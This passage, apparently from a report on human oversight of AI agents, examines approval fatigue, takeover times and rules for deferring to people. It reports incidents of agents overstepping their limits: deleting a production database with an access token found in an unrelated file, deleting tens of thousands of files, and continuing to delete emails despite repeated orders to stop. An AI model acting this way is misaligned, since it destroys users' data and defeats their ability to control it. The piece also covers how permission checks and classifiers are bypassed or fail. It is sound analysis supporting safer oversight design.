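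According to underload theories, observers get bored because almost nothing happens during a watch, and their attention drifts to other thoughts. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and some studies found worse performance on an easy task than on two tasks at once. Making the task more varied or engaging has also helped. The attention of drivers who monitor automation may drift even further, since *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes them as likely to turn to activities unrelated to driving.

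In principle, an experiment with rewards can tell the theories apart. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* explains that a reward should help a bored observer, while an exhausted one needs a break. Rewards do help, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the improvement as a brief burst. The improvement counts against the simplest overload theory, because the observers evidently still had some capacity left. But its short duration is hard to explain if they only lacked motivation.

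Experiments on task difficulty conflict more directly. Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates had observers monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many signals throughout. A compromise view is that people do best with a moderate load. A recent study found this pattern, but other researchers haven't always reproduced it.

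A more promising idea is that people keep the same mental resources but become less willing to use them on the watch. According to the opportunity-cost model, they weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing, usually without noticing. This resembles the earlier calculation of whether a check is worth its cost, with a cost k that grows as the watch goes on.

The theories make similar predictions for a programmer who gets three queries a day. If watching exhausts people, the programmer should be fresh for each query unless their other work is also exhausting. If inactivity bores people, the programmer should do well as long as they have something interesting to do between queries. Under both theories, queries should therefore work better than watching, but only if the programmer is free to look away. If the company still holds them responsible for everything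 that happens between queries, they have to keep watching. Under the opportunity-cost model, a programmer with interesting work to return to may also rush the answer.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Medicine has the longest record of people answering automated requests. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their prescribing and records software, depending on the study. Many of these overrides are correct, because the clinician often has information that the software lacks. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show fatigue, and neither does a high approval rate for an agent's prompts.

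Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out the alerts that matter. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it. The data covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines that were due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

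Clinicians who received an average of one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians' workload, measured by the number of patients or visits they handled, made no measurable difference to acceptance.

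If the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, the number of reminders that a clinician accepts per visit would be proportional to

n × 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number received. This product peaks at just under three. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit, so one more reminder would have reduced the total number accepted as well as the share. A hospital that added a useful reminder could end up with less of the recommended care.

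That conclusion assumes a causal link that the study can't establish. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may have patients for whom the reminders are less suitable. The analysis adjusted for how many conditions patients had, but another result suggests that some difference remained. Clinicians accepted 91% more reminders for each extra drug warning per visit. Fatigue wouldn't explain that increase, and the researchers suspect it reflects an unmeasured difference between patients. The study provides little evidence about fatigue's effect on responses to the drug warnings themselves, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

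The results on repeated reminders seem to reflect memory more than tiredness. Clinicians overrode later copies of a reminder for the same patient 87.9% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. A person who has already answered a question has little reason to consider it again. About a quarter of all the reminders were repeats of this kind.

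Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation, but they could follow only six new reminders. Responses to just one, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But in an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to a records system's prompts to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Findings on alert volume also conflict, since an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

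Timing and relevance probably explain some of the disagreement. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. One participant felt no fatigue from the existing alerts because they were so ineffective that nobody relied on them. A hospital that asked staff only whether they were tired of alerts could mistake such a system for a healthy one.

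### Does making decisions wear people out?

A broader theory holds that making decisions is tiring, so people fall back on easy or cautious choices as the day goes on. The best-known evidence for it is a study in which judges granted parole much more often in the morning or after a food break. Critics have argued that the study probably overestimated the effect, and later studies of courts have found evidence both for and against it. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) recounts this dispute and adds that researchers studying decision fatigue rarely specified in advance what a tired decision would look like, so they could interpret many different patterns as fatigue.

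Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their tests before they analysed the main data. They studied nurses who answer Sweden's medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating and would rate calls as more urgent to be on the safe side. One comparison was between nurses who had been working for hours and nurses who had just arrived, during the overlap of the morning and afternoon shifts, when both groups took the same mix of calls. The other compared calls before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis that fatigue made no difference as under the hypothesis that it had the predicted effect.

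This is strong evidence against those two effects, but nobody checked whether the ratings were right. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, without leaning towards urgency or towards their usual rating, the tests would not have detected it. A phone call also requires more involvement than a permission prompt. Still, the Swedish result fits the finding that a clinician's total workload did not predict how they treated reminders. How much work people have done seems to matter less than what they are asked and how often the question is worth asking.

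### Fifty prompts later

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment provides the most direct evidence on approval fatigue with coding agents. Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the auto-mode classifier blocked 937. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated, and the dangerous commands never ran, whatever the testers answered.

Anthropic also reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline accounts for little of the overall failure. If all testers had refused at the early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved 874. Most of the failure therefore occurred without fatigue from the session, though some testers may have arrived with a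 habit of clicking through prompts.

It is also not certain that the 50 prompts caused the fall. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned the length of the sessions and the position of the dangerous prompt. If these depended on the testers, the long sessions may have had hastier testers than the short ones, because someone who approves everything at a glance may get through 50 prompts while a careful reader gets through 20. The figures would then show the same fall even if nobody's attention had changed.

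Even with random assignment, fatigue wouldn't be the only possible explanation, because testers also learn from the prompts they see. After 50 harmless prompts in a row, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next is harmful at about one in 52, so it is reasonable for a tester to look less closely than at the start. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving half the testers a break just before the dangerous prompt, since rest would reduce their fatigue without changing what they had learned.

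Having a person review whatever the classifier let through would have added almost nothing in this test. The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people too.

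The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers may have been less careful because they had no project at stake, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The programmer Simon Willison accepted on his weblog that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Someone who doesn't sell the classifier needs to replicate the exact percentages, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is so wide that the main result would probably hold.

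In ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that the problem is specific to permission prompts. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because users may reject a plan just to have it changed, and most permission prompts are probably harmless. Even so, people too tired to scrutinise anything would presumably approve the plans as well.

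Users also find ways to stop the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Besides lowering the catch rate, c, approval fatigue therefore also lowers r, the chance that a harmful action reaches a person, because it drives people to switch the prompts off.

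### Time pressure, lost sleep and mental strain

Stress could make automation bias worse, because accepting the system's answer is the quickest way to finish. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

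The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The 38 harmful reversals mentioned earlier come from this experiment. Nineteen happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it did seem to make them larger. The final estimates in these cases missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with time pressure and 19.4 without it.

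With only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread in both, that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the images, though, the experts' reliance on the AI showed a small but statistically significant increase under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's prediction) to 1 (adopting it).

Relying on the AI was not necessarily a mistake. Under time pressure, the experts' average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 with the AI. Even without time pressure, their average error working alone was 13.6. A person who is short of time and has a fairly good system probably should rely on it more, but will then also follow it further when it is badly wrong. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people under time pressure relied more on automation in one earlier study and less in another. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual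 pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

Sleep loss affects sustained monitoring more clearly than it affects how people use automated advice. Hemmerich and colleagues report that it worsens the vigilance decrement, especially in demanding tasks. In a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, participants used a decision aid to manage faults in a simulated process, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When short of sleep, they checked the aid more carefully and were less prone to automation bias, but they did worse on a secondary task. Perhaps people who know they are tired compensate for it, at least over a single night and with an experimenter present.

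Research on whether supervising AI is itself tiring is newer and so far relies mostly on self-reports. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers for Boston Consulting Group. Among those who use AI, 14% said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026), with 18% saying so in software development and 26% in marketing (ITPro). Workers whose use of AI needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026).

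These differences are modest, and they don't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with harder jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes, but the survey did not measure how many of the AI's errors they caught. The Swedish nurses are a reason for caution, because work that seems certain to tire people did not change their decisions in the ways the researchers expected.

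### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. Their proposals include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long or risky jobs over several people. There is good evidence that breaks help when the job is to watch. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in performance, as could feedback on how people were doing. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline but took up about a tenth of the working time.

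The case for breaks is weaker for people who answer requests. The nurses' ratings did not change after a break, and a programmer who has learned that prompts are nearly always harmless will still believe it after one. Letting people set the pace may help more. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people perform better on vigilance tasks when they control how fast the material comes, and an agent that waits for an answer gives them that control.

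Rotating observers is sensible for watching tasks, and the timing of the decline suggests short turns. If half of the loss comes within 15 minutes, changing observers every two hours is much too infrequent. But each new observer has to work out what the system has been doing, which takes a moment with a clock hand and longer with an agent that is halfway through rewriting a program. Mitchell and colleagues give no measurements of how much rotation improves the oversight of agents.

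Removing useless requests addresses approval fatigue more directly. Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with alerts that repeat for the same patient, and they cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Pharmacists presumably overrode nearly all of the retired alerts, so removing them would have lowered the rate somewhat even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully.

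Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Anthropic's dangerous prompt was also a planted error. If a reviewer misses a planted error, an organisation could treat that as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or more training.

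Planted errors might also improve performance directly, because they provide the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports that people who train with frequent signals later detect more, even when signals become rare. Planted errors therefore seem useful in training, whether or not they help on the job.

Planted prompts are a slow way to measure one person's catch rate. A reviewer who catches five of ten plants could have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Measuring the rate to within ten points takes almost 100 plants, or about ten working weeks if one prompt in 50 is a plant and the reviewer answers 100 prompts a day. A company can get a result much sooner by pooling data from a whole team. Pooling would also ease a worry that Mitchell and colleagues raise about all such monitoring, that managers will use the data to judge individual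 workers.

They also warn that people may start to work towards the measure. Reviewers could learn to recognise the style of the planted errors and catch nearly all of them while still missing natural ones. Planted errors also use up attention. Two more prompts make little difference to someone who answers 100 a day, but one planted error a day would give someone who normally gets three queries a third more to answer.

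## How much time does a person need to step in?

An overseer who recognises an error still has to stop it in time, which is the factor t in the earlier formula r × c × t. A signal has to travel from the machine to the person, and the person's command has to travel back. In between, the person has to notice the signal, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The response comes in time only if

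transmission + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time available

The time available to step in ends when doing so can no longer prevent the harm, usually before the harm occurs. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes", but they don't specify how long that is. The best measurements come from research on automated cars.

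### Braking at 30 metres per second

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it sounds an alarm because a lorry is standing still 150 metres ahead. The driver needs half a second to notice the alarm, a second to look up and understand the scene, half a second to decide to brake, and another second to reach the pedal and press it. In those three seconds the car travels 90 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so the car needs 154 metres and has only 150. It hits the lorry at about 28 km/h.

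The lorry was five seconds away when the alarm sounded, and the driver had to be braking within 2.9 seconds to avoid hitting it. A driver who started braking half a second later than that would hit the lorry at about 59 km/h.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time here means the time from the request or hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

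A few factors explain much of this variation. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to respond when they were holding a phone or another device. In a handful of studies, they responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible or vibrating request than to a purely visual one. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency, so a slow takeover doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have responded faster.

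*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested how long 26 drivers needed to take control without time pressure. They sat in a simulated car on a motorway at 70 miles per hour and either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. The car prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, in normal traffic. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more.

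Drivers may react faster in these experiments than they would on the road. Eriksson and Stanton's participants knew that another request would come within a minute. Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. A driver who has to take over once a year will probably respond more like someone doing it for the first time.

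### Why the average misleads

A warning long enough for the average driver is too short for many others. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. A three-second warning would then be too short in about 41% of takeovers. One takeover in 100 would take more than eight seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 11.5 seconds.

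Conditions that make people slower to take over also make their reaction times vary more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a condition's average takeover time and its standard deviation. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers may be much slower than the group averages suggest, and that the collisions come from these outliers. Manufacturers should therefore plan for the slowest drivers they can reasonably expect.

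UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver watching the road. The car must ask the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, slow down and stop by itself. Unless it has a severe fault, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to do this. In the invented example, ten seconds would be too short for 270 out of every 100,000 takeovers. In those cases the car would start to stop by itself, which carries some risk on a motorway but far less than a car that nobody controls.

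A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in ten seconds, and it can't always detect a hazard that far ahead. The regulation therefore also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, leaving people the decisions that can wait.

### Hands on the wheel, but not yet in control

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, so it doesn't measure how well they drive afterwards. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds switched the automation off either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road. In both conditions, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers who could predict the handover steered better than those who had been looking away.

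People take over less well when they are hurried. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 11 studies, which found that drivers given longer warnings took over more slowly but better, and that a fully distracted driver needed at least seven seconds. Eriksson warned that if a car gives only seven seconds' notice of a routine handover, its driver may swerve, brake harshly or suddenly change lanes.

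### What people lose when they stop following

To take over, a driver who has been reading must move their hands to the wheel and also know which lanes are free, how fast the car behind is approaching and why the automation disengaged. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition of it is perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

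In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automating decisions affects this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which later failed. Those who had worked with full automation were then slower to decide on their own than those who had worked with partial automation. They had perceived the information well enough but understood it less well, which suggests that showing them more data would not have solved the problem.

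Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly gets no such preparation and has to act on minimal information.

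The operator also loses skill. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long time only monitoring, and that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills operators had learned by doing the work manually. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training.

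Later evidence supports this, though it is uneven. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Overseeing a software agent consists almost entirely of such mental tasks.

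The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

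The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a drop of that size within three months would be alarming among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the centres also carried out more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, counting those with AI, compared with 795), so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or looked less carefully because they were used to having help. Practice without AI would presumably restore their attention faster than a lost skill.

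People may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging, a skill that overseers of coding agents need. The exercise was short, so it is weak evidence of effects over a career.

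### What this means for rare queries

A query-based design can cause both problems at once. A programmer who hears from an agent three times a day hasn't followed the work that led to each query, and over months may lose the skill to judge the answer. In the earlier table of invented numbers, people who see few queries recognise half of the errors. That share is too high if they no longer understand the project.

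While the agent waits for an answer, the programmer can catch up. If this takes 15 minutes per query, as it did for Bainbridge's quicker operators, three queries a day take 45 minutes. A company that counts only interruptions will underestimate the time they take, and may be surprised when its programmers start to answer queries without reading them. A query that explains what the agent has done, what it wants to do and what could go wrong would help the programmer catch up faster, but the programmer would then depend on the agent's account of events.

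Operators also need practice. Bainbridge suggested that they could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Programmers could similarly write and debug some of the code themselves. This would take up some of the time the agent saves, so companies will be tempted to skip it.

### Two fatal failures

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. The car's safety operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking down at a phone until about one second before the crash.

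The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so Herzberg was roughly 110 metres away when the software detected her. From that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in about 59 metres. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Nearly all the time passed before the operator noticed anything, so faster reflexes would have made little difference. Uber had also designed the job badly, by relying on one person to watch for rare emergencies in a car that usually drove itself without trouble.

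In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile crews were paying attention but had too little time to judge what they saw. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet, which the system classified as a radar-homing missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. The jet had not responded to the electronic signals used to identify friendly planes, and the battery had poor communications with other units that might have helped. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

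A person can easily press a button within a minute, but that is little time to find independent evidence that a computer is wrong. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, not on identifying false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't know that, and if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Neither firing nor waiting was a safe default, so more time would have helped only if it came with better information.

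### Agents that finish first

Software agents can do serious damage in less time than the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed to take the wheel. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, along with the backups stored beside it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. To fix it, the agent deleted a storage volume with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

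In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is quick for an event nobody expected, but the data had gone long before. Even if he had been watching and had pressed a stop button after two seconds, he probably would not have saved the data, because the button would have stopped the agent but not the request already with Railway.

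Other deletions take longer, but they still do much of their damage before a person can respond. A developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The details are hard to confirm because the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, as SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, it removed about 470 a second, so a developer who stopped it after 20 seconds would already have lost about 9,400.

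In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, quickly noticed that an AI agent was deleting her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing, tells it at 6:01 not to continue, and is still ordering it to stop at 6:03. It stopped only after she ran to the computer hosting it and killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, as the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records.

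Yue's main difficulty was that her messages appeared in the chat without interrupting the work, so they were requests to the agent rather than a stop button. A blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026), describes a case from July in which Claude Code accidentally started a command that erased files at an Indian heritage society for about four minutes. The agent tried to stop the command, but its own safety classifier blocked the attempts, and the user eventually shut the environment down by hand. The account rests on a single weak source, but if it is accurate, a control meant to prevent harm also blocked the quickest way to end it.

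Some users had plenty of time to step in but didn't notice the problem. Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quotes an agent's report that a deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Another user, in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, only realised that an agent was deleting the contents of a laptop when error messages appeared, and lost 700 gigabytes. A stop button could have saved much of this data if the users had known to press it. These are users' own accounts and don't show how often such deletions happen.

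People may have even less time to step in when several agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its concerns. One person might stop one agent within 20 seconds, but not ten agents that make the same mistake at once.

### Making the irreversible step wait

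Since people can't become fast enough, it makes more sense to slow the machine down at the point where harm becomes permanent. Railway already did this for volumes deleted through its website, keeping the data for 48 hours and emailing a link to restore it. Deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to a customer who had lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did. Agents normally use the programming interface, so their deletions usually lacked this protection, even though users had the least time to react to them.

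Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those of backups. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* sums up the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow". A customer now has 48 hours to step in instead of nine seconds, and Crane's ten minutes would have been enough.

A delay still depends on someone noticing, because the deletion goes ahead if nobody objects. With a required approval, nothing happens until a person answers, so a slow response delays the work but doesn't lose data. Approval is better for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment or publishing a password. For ordinary deletions, an undo period interrupts people less and works even when a reviewer would have approved the deletion by mistake. In November 2026, a law professor used earlier versions kept by Dropbox to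 recover a year of lecture notes that Claude had deleted (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

The software that carries out the action has to enforce the pause, because an instruction to the agent isn't reliable enough. Yue had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval, but her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. PocketOS had also given its agent explicit safety rules. If the mail program or the cloud provider enforces the pause, the agent doesn't need to retain the rule.

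A pause that applies only to commands that look dangerous can also miss harmful ones that look safe. The agent that followed the Windows junctions was supposedly clearing out a test folder, and a reviewer who saw that command might well have approved it. A delay built into the storage system would have applied to those files whatever the command looked like. When a person has to approve an action, a pause removes the time pressure but not the problems that led most of Anthropic's testers to approve a dangerous command.

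## How can a system decide when to ask a person?

A system that pauses too rarely before irreversible steps lets harmful actions through unseen, but one that pauses at every step brings back approval fatigue. Designers therefore need a rule for when to pause. The rules they use range from a plain list of risky commands to a second AI model that reviews the first.

### Rules by type of action

The simplest rule is to ask a person before any type of action that can do lasting harm. The system checks the action, such as the text of a command and the files it affects, against a list of these types and asks if it finds a match. The check doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so an agent that is sure of a bad plan still has to stop before a listed action.

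According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode begins with rules of this kind. The agent can read and search files without review, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project need further review. Users can add "ask" rules, which bring up a prompt for a given command, and "deny" rules, which block it.

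Fixed rules are easy to inspect, and they stay in force. A user can also tell the agent in conversation not to push code (upload it to a shared server), and auto mode will then block pushes. But that instruction can be lost when the software condenses the conversation, as happened with Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

The main weakness of these rules is that the same type of action can be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one leaks it. Asking a person about every push produces many pointless questions, while never asking misses the leak. A designer can add the destination to the rule, but then the system needs information about which destinations are private, and the next distinction will require some other information.

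Rules that match the wording of a command can also miss a differently worded command with the same effect. In one optional setting of Claude Code, the agent writes a program that issues commands, and those commands can take forms that the user's rules don't match.

Users also weaken the rules by adding very broad exceptions, as many Claude Code users have done. Auto mode disables these exceptions while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one test command.

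### Asking when a mistake costs more than a question

A list of risky types does not reflect how likely a mistake is. C. K. Chow published a calculation that does, in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that classify things such as written characters. Chow's machine could either name the character or reject it, which today usually means leaving it to a person.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard version, in which an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed penalty below 0.5. The machine should reject when its chance of being right is no higher than 1 minus the rejection penalty. If that penalty is 0.1, the machine keeps only the characters it is more than 90% sure of. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty must be lower for a rejection than for an error, since otherwise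 the machine would do better to guess every time.

The cost of rejection need not be the same for every case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which it varies. For a system that can ask a person, that cost has two parts: the person's time and the person's own mistakes. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, h the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has made it, H the loss from a wrong decision, and k the cost of asking. The system should ask when

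p × H > k + h × H

Suppose p is 5%, H is 100 and k is 1. Acting alone then has an expected loss of 5. If h is 2%, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 2 = 3, so the system should ask. If fatigue raises h to 6%, the expected loss from asking rises to 1 + 6 = 7, which is worse than acting alone. The two options have the same expected loss when h is 4%.

High stakes alone therefore don't justify asking a person. If the person is wrong more often than the system, raising H from 100 to 10,000 makes asking worse. Anyone who wants a human to make the most serious decisions would first need to make that person's judgement better than the system's, for instance by giving them more time or information.

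When the query asks someone to approve an action, h depends on the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. If 5% of the actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of those, harmful actions that get through make up 2% of the total. This matches the favourable case above, provided the reviewer refuses no sound actions. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, that figure would be 4.3%. The expected loss from asking would then be 5.3, slightly more than from not asking, even if the reviewer refused no sound actions.

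The inequality fails if the system's estimate of p is wrong. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but real systems have to estimate them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when those estimates are far off. In the example with h at 2%, an overconfident system that puts its error chance at 1% when it is really 5% will compare 1 with 3 and go ahead, even though asking would help.

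A system can correct its estimates from experience, but it gets the right answer only for the cases it hands over. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for a language model that either answers a question or passes it to a human expert. The system measures confidence by how many of several generated answers agree. The model's accuracy at each level of agreement is unknown at first, and a few early answers that happen to be right could make an unreliable level look safe. The system would then stop passing on questions at that level and never get the answers needed to correct the mistake.

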